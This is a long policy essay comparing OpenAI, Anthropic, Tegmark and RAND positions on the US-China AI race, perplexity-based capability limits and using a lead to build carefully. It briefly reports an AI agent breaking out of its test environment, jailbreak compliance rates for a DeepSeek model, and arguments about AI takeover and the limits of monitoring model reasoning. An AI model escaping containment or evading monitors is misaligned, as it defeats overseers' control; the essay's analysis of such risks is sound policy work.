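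### Does the China argument serve OpenAI's interests?

Each of these requests would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. Overriding state laws would save it the cost of complying with them. Strong fair-use protection would help it in court, where *The New York Times* had been suing it over training data since December 2023. A tax credit would make its data centres cheaper, and chip controls would hold back a competitor that charged less.

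According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Altman's 2024 article had an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) asked in its headline whether OpenAI and Google "want more for less", and noted that OpenAI was seeking looser rules for American companies and tighter restrictions on China.

OpenAI says that its interests and the country's coincide. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the company said its proposals would together strengthen the American lead, and through it economic growth, competitiveness and national security. That may be true, but the argument is weaker for some requests than for others. A shortage of electricity would hold back every American developer, so the case for building more power plants does not depend on OpenAI's profits. On copyright, Congress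 could have secured the supply of training data by letting companies use any work for a set fee. Competition with China is therefore a much weaker reason for giving American developers the data free than for making sure they can get it.

OpenAI also asked for few restraints on its own AI development. Its 2025 proposals would place the firmest limits on China, while American companies would work with the federal government voluntarily.

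### The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026

In 2026, Altman began to argue for limits on American companies too. In September he supported independent auditors and shared safety standards, though Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that he did not think pacing AI meant stopping it. In October he described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier company to agree on one.

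On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which they could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Their reason for limiting capability itself, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

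They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, following an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published on 22 November. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

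A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, on internal code it kept out of the training data.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss at the time of GPT-3.5 as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2.0. He also expects existing methods of checking models to become less effective. He therefore wants companies to stop at a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current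 practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also left out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki, who gave a range of scores and an example of a milestone, but it is fair to say that nobody has yet committed to a number. OpenAI had shown some willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage. Constantin reports that the company suspended work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its test environment, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

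### Kaplan's reply and the trouble with perplexity

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. He objects to using it alone as a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it.

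His main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index are 127 and 142.5. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. A limit on loss would treat the two models the same. Companies that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

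Ivanov roughly quantifies this problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once a cap gives companies a reason to look for gains elsewhere.

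Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. A company that splits the file into 1,250 tokens would report a loss of 0.80, and one that splits it into 1,500 would report 0.67. Only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but each company also tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan suggests outside evaluators who would work inside the companies, which would bring back a little of the inspection OpenAI proposed in 2023.

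### Whether the limits depend on a lead or on China

Neither principle requires the United States to be ahead or China to take part. A limit would apply once a model reached a certain capability, as under the 2023 proposal. Altman and Brockman want "every frontier lab" to make the commitment, which would include Chinese companies if they reached the frontier. Altman had also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But Altman and Brockman have not abandoned national competition, and they write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

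A limit that bound only American companies would eventually erase their lead. If they were eight months ahead when they reached it, and they stopped completely while their Chinese rivals did not, the lead would be gone in eight months. If the limit only halved their progress, which is the largest effect Ivanov expects, the lead would last about sixteen months. A cap on perplexity could therefore work without China's participation for longer than a full halt could, but only because it restrains the companies less. Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, and the same argument applies to cautious countries.

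Checking might be easier in China's case than in America's. Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so outsiders can measure the perplexity of any pretrained version its developer releases, while the strongest American models are private. Pachocki accepted some loss of secrecy to start the process. He concedes, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands. Aschenbrenner would have kept such information from China.

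OpenAI's answers to the four questions changed as follows:

| Question | 2024–2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How large a lead, and over whom? | No stated size; a US-led coalition ahead of China and other authoritarian states | No required lead |
| What is the lead for? | Spreading AI's benefits and democratic values; from 2025, also economic growth and national security | No role in the proposed limits, which aim to keep people in control |
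| What restraint follows, and who accepts it? | Unspecified international norms; export controls on China | Shared limits on capability for every frontier company that agrees |
| What sets it off, and who judges? | No stated event or judge | A model reaches an agreed score; the company must then show adequate safeguards, to a judge not yet named |

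## Amodei's entente: a coalition that wins and then offers terms

Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, less than three months after Altman's article. Amodei often talks about AI's dangers, but in this essay he wanted to describe how good the future could be if everything went right. He assumes that powerful AI arrives, perhaps as early as 2026, and considers the next five to ten years. Most of the essay is about medicine, mental health and poverty. The "entente strategy" takes up a couple of paragraphs in the section "Peace and governance", and he offers it only as his current guess at the best approach.

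Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and he thinks people generally get to use new treatments once they exist. He sees no similar reason for AI to favour peace or democracy. It could help either side in a conflict, and it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He also notes that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal, which did not happen. He concludes that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The second aim goes well beyond defence, and it limits what the coalition could offer a dictator.

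### How the coalition would win

The coalition starts by securing its supply chain. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands, so the United States needs partners even to keep its own companies supplied. The coalition also blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment, as American export controls have tried to do since 2022. At the same time it "scales quickly", training larger models on more compute as fast as it can. Denying chips to rivals can widen the coalition's lead without speeding up its own development, but scaling quickly does so by bringing powerful AI closer, and that step has drawn most of the criticism.

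Once ahead, the coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to a growing number of countries that agree to support its strategy of promoting democracy. Poor countries would have strong reasons to accept, since Amodei says these benefits could include defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty.

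As more countries join the coalition, those outside it have fewer allies and more to lose. Amodei expects the coalition to isolate its worst adversaries until they are better off taking the same deal as everyone else. They would "give up competing with democracies" and in return receive all the benefits and avoid a war with a stronger enemy.

Amodei does not define "competing". To stop competing, a country might have to stop training frontier models, stop using AI in its armed forces, or stop trying to extend its influence abroad. China could accept one of these and refuse the others. Amodei also does not explain how the coalition would check that a country had kept its side of the deal.

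Amodei's terms are also harder for an authoritarian government to accept than Aschenbrenner's, even if they would do more for the people living under it. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their better AI to "win the information war" by giving people in autocracies news and AI services that their governments cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A dictator would have to assume that the benefits included helping his subjects overthrow him. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

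### Atoms for Peace and an "eternal 1991"

Amodei describes the sharing of benefits as "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology. Both offer countries something valuable on a condition. A dictatorship could accept Eisenhower's condition that it not build a bomb and remain a dictatorship, but it could not sincerely accept Amodei's condition that it support a strategy to promote democracy.

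Atoms for Peace also spread some of the means of making weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. An AI coalition might avoid this problem by sending medicines abroad, or by letting foreigners use models that stay in its own data centres. The recipients would depend on a service that the coalition could cut off. Many small countries already depend on larger ones in this way, but a great power would find it much harder to accept.

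Amodei's other comparison is with 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without a military equal. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had recently written of the "end of history", a final victory for liberal democracy. Amodei hopes AI could make that moment last, in an "eternal 1991", though he acknowledges that Fukuyama's prediction has not come true so far. The original 1991 gave democracies an enormous advantage, but within a generation, by Amodei's description, the world seemed headed for a second cold war.

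Amodei says that the coalition's advantage could be "even just a temporary one", and that democracies may be able to make it durable. The bargain is the clearest way to do this, because a rival that stops competing also stops catching up. But a rival that expects the lead to disappear in two years has good reason to refuse the deal and wait.

The value of a short lead depends, as in Aschenbrenner's argument, on how fast technology is advancing. Amodei's forecast for biology implies a similar pace, roughly ten times the normal one, but he does not apply it to weapons. He also expects less from recursive self-improvement than Aschenbrenner does. In a footnote, he writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. He therefore has less reason to think a lead of a few months would be decisive,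 and he never says how long a "temporary" lead would last.

### What the coalition would have to give up

As in Aschenbrenner's offer, the rival accepts the limits. Sharing the benefits may be expensive, but it does not restrict what the coalition builds or how the coalition uses it. Amodei does not say that the coalition would slow down at any stage, let in inspectors or promise not to attack, although Aschenbrenner's offer includes that last promise.

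Amodei comes closest to restraint when he writes that democracies probably do not need to spread propaganda of their own and can counter their enemies' efforts instead. He also writes that the plan would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance carrot and stick. These are hopes about how leaders will behave, and no outsider could hold the coalition to them.

The essay's subject partly explains the omission. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in 2026, Amodei describes the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed", so he had assumed safety. That assumption is reasonable for the later steps of the plan, when the coalition already has AI that works and is sharing the results. It is much less reasonable for scaling quickly, which happens while researchers are still trying to address the risks. Since 2025, Amodei has put more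 weight on using a lead to build carefully.

Chips for Peace, a framework published by the legal research institute LawAI, also proposes a coalition and also takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The first of its three aims is to prevent catastrophes from future frontier systems, whether through accidents or deliberate misuse. A coalition founded for that purpose would have a reason to restrain its own companies, whereas one founded to beat authoritarian states has a reason not to.

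Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold a "clear advantage" over authoritarian states, but he does not say for how long. The advantage is meant to provide protection, spread democracy and give the coalition bargaining power. The restraint would fall on the rival and begin when the rival decides that it can no longer do better by holding out, regardless of any finding about AI safety.

### The RAND paper

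Amodei says in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the plan he describes. Tegmark accordingly attributed the term to both RAND and Amodei. RAND does not appear to have released a paper under that title in the two years since, though it may have changed the name or kept the work private. The nearest published text is the December 2024 paper on "coalition defense" by Zelikow and colleagues, including the head of RAND. Readers still have to rely on Amodei's short passage for the whole sequence, from scarce chips to the final bargain.

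RAND has since published a good deal about AGI competition and set up the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, but its researchers have not settled on the entente or any other single strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, complained that few people were working on a comprehensive national strategy, and set out six possible types. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course events take, and to keep its options open. They state outright that their plan is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

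Other RAND researchers have used game theory to study the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon applied the prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026) modelled the race as a series of moves by the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Models with two main players can show why both countries race, but they are less useful for judging Amodei's plan, which depends on many other countries changing sides.

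Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is the RAND essay that conflicts most directly with the entente. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with advances in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery may take years to test and manufacture. He therefore doubts that any single moment will give one country the chance to impose its will. If he is right, the coalition may stay ahead for years without ever being able to dictate terms.

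Mazarr still wants the United States to invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. But he also wants Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them. Amodei's bargain places no such limit on the stronger side. Mazarr relies most on resilience, including well-protected infrastructure and a guaranteed ability to retaliate. His case depends on his forecast that progress will be gradual. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change everything, and that leaders who merely believed in one might act rashly.

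In another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity cannot enjoy AI's benefits without a security system that keeps competing powers reasonably stable. Amodei would get that stability from one side's superiority. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, also from RAND, Cibralic (2026) argues that leaders may put their own citizens first only after ruling out strategies that carry too great a risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm to anyone. On that view, a government would have to ask whether scaling quickly created such a risk before it counted the advantages for democracy. A supporter of the entente could answer that permanent dictatorship is irreversible too. Although Tegmark is sure which catastrophe is more likely, Cibralic's rule would leave the government to compare the two.

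### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark replied to Amodei within the month in *The Hopium Wars*. He takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety in order to win. He calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose enormously as soon as either one builds AGI, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

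Because the argument rests only on AGI arriving before the means to control it, it matters little to Tegmark whether AGI comes in five years or fifteen. Expert forecasts had moved from decades to years, he notes, while the control problem had turned out to be harder than many researchers expected. He gives several reasons for thinking that they would not solve it in time:

- Most work that companies call "alignment" trains models not to say harmful things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which would leave the views intact.
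- The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, programming tools and other software, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.
- The leading companies were spending far less on control than on making their systems more capable, and many safety researchers had resigned in protest.

Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claims to have a secret plan, he thinks it is lying, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner to use the plan. This argument is not conclusive, since a company might keep a plan secret because it was unfinished or revealed too much about how its models worked.

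Tegmark also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that humans will keep control. He expects an "eternal 1984" with an AI as Big Brother, rather than the "eternal 1991" Amodei hopes for.

Tegmark offers less support for his claim that Western racing would make China race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an extract from a critique of one of Amodei's later essays, suggests how this could happen. It faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. A coalition that announces military superiority as its goal would find it hard to persuade Beijing that it was only defending itself. But the security dilemma does not show that China would hold back if the coalition did, and Tegmark's alternative depends on that.

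### Tool AI under national standards

Tegmark instead wants "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, medical research and even today's military systems, since commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. He would let companies build such tools at full speed if they met national safety standards. He thinks these tools would deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI.

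The standards would be strictest for the most dangerous systems, and developers would have to prove safety with numbers. Tegmark notes that jet engines must fail less than 0.0001% of the time per hour of use, and that a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Nobody can give a comparable figure for AGI, so it would have to wait, like a drug without approval. For potentially uncontrollable systems, the rules would cover development as well as release. Companies would have a strong incentive to solve the control problem because they could not profit from AGI until they had. Tegmark would accept a delay of a couple of decades.

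Tegmark does not think restrictions on AI have to begin with a treaty. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a domestic company to build something that could remove it from power, so each would restrict its own companies out of self-interest. The two governments could then align their rules and jointly "strong-arm" other countries into adopting them, so that developers could not move to wherever the law was weakest. Tegmark calls this outcome a "detente". Its last stage looks a little like Amodei's coalition, since powerful countries press others to comply, but China is one of those powerful countries, and they have all restricted themselves first.

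### Replies to Tegmark

Many of the readers who replied to Tegmark's essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, shared his fears, but several objected to his definition of "tool AI". A commenter named Gordon pointed out that if the term just means controllable AI, Tegmark's plan amounts to building AI safely, without saying how. The label works well for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is much harder to apply to a general assistant, which might be harmless itself but could, as another commenter warned, write dangerous code for anyone who asked. Tegmark replied that the standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. A third reader asked about o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Nobody could give a numerical safety guarantee for it, so the standards might have blocked that whole line of research. Tegmark might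 accept that result, but it would mean giving up much more than AGI.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. A government could set strict standards for commercial products and still pursue AGI in a secret military programme. One commenter argued that self-interest alone would prevent this only if everyone already agreed that AGI was probably uncontrollable, which is the point in dispute. Otherwise each government would need a way to verify what the other was doing. Another commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring dangerous AI within reach of small data centres in about a decade, and then of home computers. He thought governments would eventually have to confiscate powerful PCs and inspect one another's military sites, but he did not believe they would. This objection also applies to the entente. If AGI becomes that cheap, an adversary that has promised to stop competing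 can break its promise at a small, hidden site, and the coalition's control of chips becomes much less useful.

Other readers doubted that the race was suicidal. One argued that researchers had decent plans for aligning AI agents built on language models, though nobody had tested them enough to justify rushing ahead. Another, Noosphere89, thought that Tegmark's demand for mathematical guarantees was impractical and that only one of many safety methods had to work. Tegmark answered that it would be crazy to ask less of AGI than of an aeroplane. In a later post, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely".

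Noosphere89 also raised the fear behind Amodei's plan, that an authoritarian government might use AI to stay in power forever. He put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody tried to prevent it. Anyone who held those views would find the entente attractive. Tegmark replied that even then, it would be crazy for either country to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He argued that both could keep improving their AI tools while nuclear deterrence continued to protect each from the other.

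People may disagree less about dictatorship than they seem to. Another commenter observed that an authoritarian government can rule through AI only if people keep control of the AI, so that

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, if people keep control) × P(people keep control).

Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance of permanent authoritarianism if people keep control of AI. One is 90% confident that people will keep control, so the overall chance of permanent authoritarianism is 54% and the chance of losing control is 10%. The other is only 20% confident, which gives 12% and 80%. The first will want to beat China and the second will want to stop the race, although they have the same opinion of authoritarian governments.

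The plan also assumes that the winners would remain democracies. Some of the commenters asked who would command a powerful AI owned by the American government, and what checks and balances would remain if the president did. Others, from outside the United States, asked why they should expect to be safer under American superiority when China has been less inclined to intervene abroad. Current Affairs later attacked Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while offering his technology to an American military whose recent conduct the magazine considered lawless. Amodei does worry about abuses within democracies and hopes that AI will make their courts and public services fairer. But his entente passage includes no democratic standard that members would have to keep meeting, so the coalition's leading member could stop being a democracy after the coalition had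 won.

### What would make an entente right

A commenter named Akash asked Tegmark whether anything would make him support an entente. Akash would support one given strong evidence that a major power had refused to cooperate and was heading for AGI with much worse safety plans. The United States would then have to try to get there first or hope that its rival changed course. Akash did not think such evidence existed in October 2024, and warned that many people had an incentive to pretend it did. Tegmark did not name a condition, but repeated that each country should hold back for its own sake, whatever the other agreed to.

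Another commenter replied that a country could sensibly race even if it thought AI would probably take over. To use invented numbers, the United States might value having AGI under its control at 100 and an AI takeover at 0. If it races, it builds AGI first, but has only a 10% chance of keeping control because it rushed. If it holds back and China builds AGI, China has a 20% chance of keeping control. If both hold back, they have a world of useful tools, which the United States values at 80.

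| China's behaviour | Value to the US of AGI under Chinese control | Expected value if the US holds back | Expected value if the US races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races regardless | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Races regardless | 60 | 12 | 10 |
| Holds back if the US does | Does not arise | 80 | 10 |

In the top row, racing is the better choice even though it ends in disaster nine times out of ten. It stops being better if Chinese control of AGI would be bad but tolerable, and it is a terrible one if China would have held back. Tegmark's premise is that nobody could control AGI at all. If that is true, he is right that racing could never beat holding back, because it would score 0 in every row. Amodei's plan makes sense only if there is a reasonable chance of keeping control, China is likely to race whatever the coalition does, and Chinese control of AGI would be much worse than American control.

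The same commenter also suggested that a country well ahead of its rival might have room to develop AGI more safely. In the example, a large enough lead might raise the chance of keeping control from 10% to 50%, and the value of racing from 10 to 50. Racing would then be clearly right if China raced regardless, but still wrong if China would have held back. The improvement depends on the leader using some of its lead to work on safety, and in 2024 Amodei had not said that the coalition would do so.

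## Anthropic since 2025: a lead as time to build carefully

In October 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to win first and then offer terms to their rivals, and he did not say that the winners would slow down. Within four months he was arguing that they could use part of their lead to make AI safer. This brought him close to Aschenbrenner, who also wanted a lead that could be used this way. In June 2026 Anthropic added a different idea, a joint pause by companies in several countries, each checking that the others had stopped.

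### One AI power or two

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the cheap reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025 made export controls more important, though some people had concluded from it that the controls had failed. He reasoned that a company with more chips can still train a better model, however efficient everyone becomes. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year, and companies put the savings into smarter models. DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with that trend.

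Amodei expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips, but Chinese companies might not. If Chinese companies did get them, the world would be "bipolar", and he thought China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might use their AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

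He did not think smuggling would close the gap. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and had probably smuggled some of them. A company can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide tens of billions.

Amodei clearly preferred the unipolar world, but he did not suggest that anyone in it would slow down. He wrote in a footnote that the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share AI's benefits in science and medicine. 404 Media objected in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. The objection is fair, because Amodei considered which countries would have powerful AI but not the rules they might agree on. He soon explained why he expected little from such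 rules.

### From a lead to a buffer

In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, neither could spare the time. He called this his best guess and conceded that it might be futile.

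Opponents of American AI safety laws often argue that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. Amodei agreed, and his answer was export controls. Holding a rival back can keep a country ahead while leaving it more time for care than going faster would. He still thought some acceleration would be necessary.

Amodei put the idea in writing in April, in an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He hoped researchers would develop something like a brain scan that could show whether a model was inclined to lie or seek power. He would bet that they would have one within five to ten years, but he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thought export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. If China reached powerful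 AI at the same time, he thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible.

By these figures the buffer was too short, because the scan would be ready in 2030 at the earliest. If powerful AI were due in 2027, democracies that used up a two-year lead would still be a year short. Amodei pointed out that partial progress helps, and Anthropic was aiming to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. Extra time might therefore make the systems more likely to be safe without making anyone sure that they were.

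Anthropic asked governments to help democracies lead in AI, but it did not ask them to slow development. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it called the summit a "missed opportunity". It said that democracies must lead in AI, and that governments should pay more attention to who gets chips and make AI companies be open about their safety plans. In March, Anthropic (2025) advised the White House to strengthen export controls to "widen the U.S. AI lead". It asked for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China, and for better security at frontier companies. It wanted the government to keep testing models for dangers, and to make the tests compulsory if evidence of critical risks appeared. It also proposed building 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, which would speed up American development and, by Amodei's own reasoning, leave less time for care.

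Amodei explained his doubts about diplomacy the same month, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He supported talks with China but was "not especially optimistic" about them. A democracy can pass laws that restrain all its companies at once, but he found it hard to imagine two rival governments slowing down much over a technology that might be worth more than everything else combined. Strong evidence that AI was about to act against human interests could change that, and he had told ChinaTalk that people who wanted a pause should make finding such evidence their first task. Without it, he expected treaties to make AI perhaps 10% safer, which he thought worth having.

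Anthropic repeated its request for chip controls throughout the year. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the White House's plan but called strict controls a crucial next step. In December, Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important factor the United States could control.

### How the buffer works

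Amodei gave the fullest account of the buffer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. It has four steps:

1. Democracies stop selling China chips, chip-making equipment and data centres.
2. Authoritarian countries therefore take a few years longer to build powerful AI.
3. Democracies spend some of that time building their own AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies".
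4. A common legal framework keeps companies within the democracies from racing one another.

Amodei thinks the delay can last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. He had been more hopeful in February 2025, when he thought Chinese chipmakers might need 10 to 15 years to catch up. The delay is useful only if powerful AI arrives soon, since China might have all the chips it needed by 2040. Amodei would withhold chips even if he expected a long wait, because he believes China is determined to build its own industry whatever Washington does.

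He describes the result as only a "slight moderation" in the pace of AI. He considers stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, he argues, that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because AI is so valuable and an agreement would be so hard to enforce.

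Amodei's case rests mainly on the difficulty of enforcing a treaty. The recipe is simple enough that one company cannot stop AI alone, but that simplicity would matter much less if governments could enforce a treaty. As a possible exception, he sees some chance of worldwide limits on AI that helps people make biological weapons, since dictators do not want terrorist attacks either.

The buffer relies on restraint by companies in the democracies, and they can begin without China's agreement. It therefore avoids the hardest part of the 2024 plan, which was persuading a rival to give up the competition.

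### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thought that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted quickly.

They would do this mostly by closing gaps in the existing controls. Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent computing power in other countries, where American export law does not reach. They also use "distillation", training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study suggests that tighter rules would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

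Chinese models are only months behind despite the United States' large advantage in compute. Anthropic attributes this partly to the talent of Chinese researchers but mostly to the loopholes. If the main reason is instead that the researchers are very good at working with fewer chips, closing the loopholes will lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic expects.

The company describes two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and China cannot match a major new American model until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this "breathing room" to set the rules for AI and have more leverage over Beijing. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this gap by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

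Anthropic also expects a lead to help with safety, because in a close race companies would rush to release models and governments would hesitate to regulate. It considers Chinese companies already less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but not that American companies would become more careful if they were further ahead.

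Anthropic never says in *2028* that the leader would slow down. It expects a lead to remove one reason for haste, which is much weaker than a plan to spend six months on safety. In the paper's better scenario, the lead is still growing. Democracies could slow down while their lead grew only if the controls slowed China even more.

Anthropic also writes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, because a lead gives the United States more influence over what other countries do. Anthropic gives no example of a rival that became more willing to negotiate as it fell further behind.

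### How much of an 18-month lead could democracies spend?

How much of their lead democracies could give up by slowing down depends on what "comfortably" ahead means. Amodei gives no figure, so the table compares four readings, using a lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. If China continues at its usual speed, as the table assumes, each month's halt shortens the lead by a month, and each month at half speed shortens it by half a month.

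| What "comfortably ahead" might mean | Lead to keep | Longest halt | Or time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of a neck-and-neck race, say 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| The bottom of Anthropic's target range | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters of the lead, as in Amodei's 2025 example | 13.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| The 18 months that remained in the same example | 18 months | None | None |

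The two middle readings seem the most natural, and they allow a halt of about five months. Even that figure assumes that officials know how large the lead is, and Anthropic admits that such estimates are uncertain. If the true lead were 15 months, a six-month halt would leave nine, which is below the company's target. A cautious government that wanted to be sure of keeping 12 months would stop for only three, and it could still lose the rest of its lead overnight through theft.

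Export controls could also replenish the lead. Suppose the controls slow Chinese companies so that they make only nine months of progress a year, measured at the normal American pace. American companies could then work at three-quarters speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead. That fits Amodei's "slight moderation" better than a sudden halt does. But the slowdown would have to begin well before the dangerous period to gain much time, and companies would be giving up a quarter of their progress before anyone had proved that they needed to.

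### Objections to the buffer

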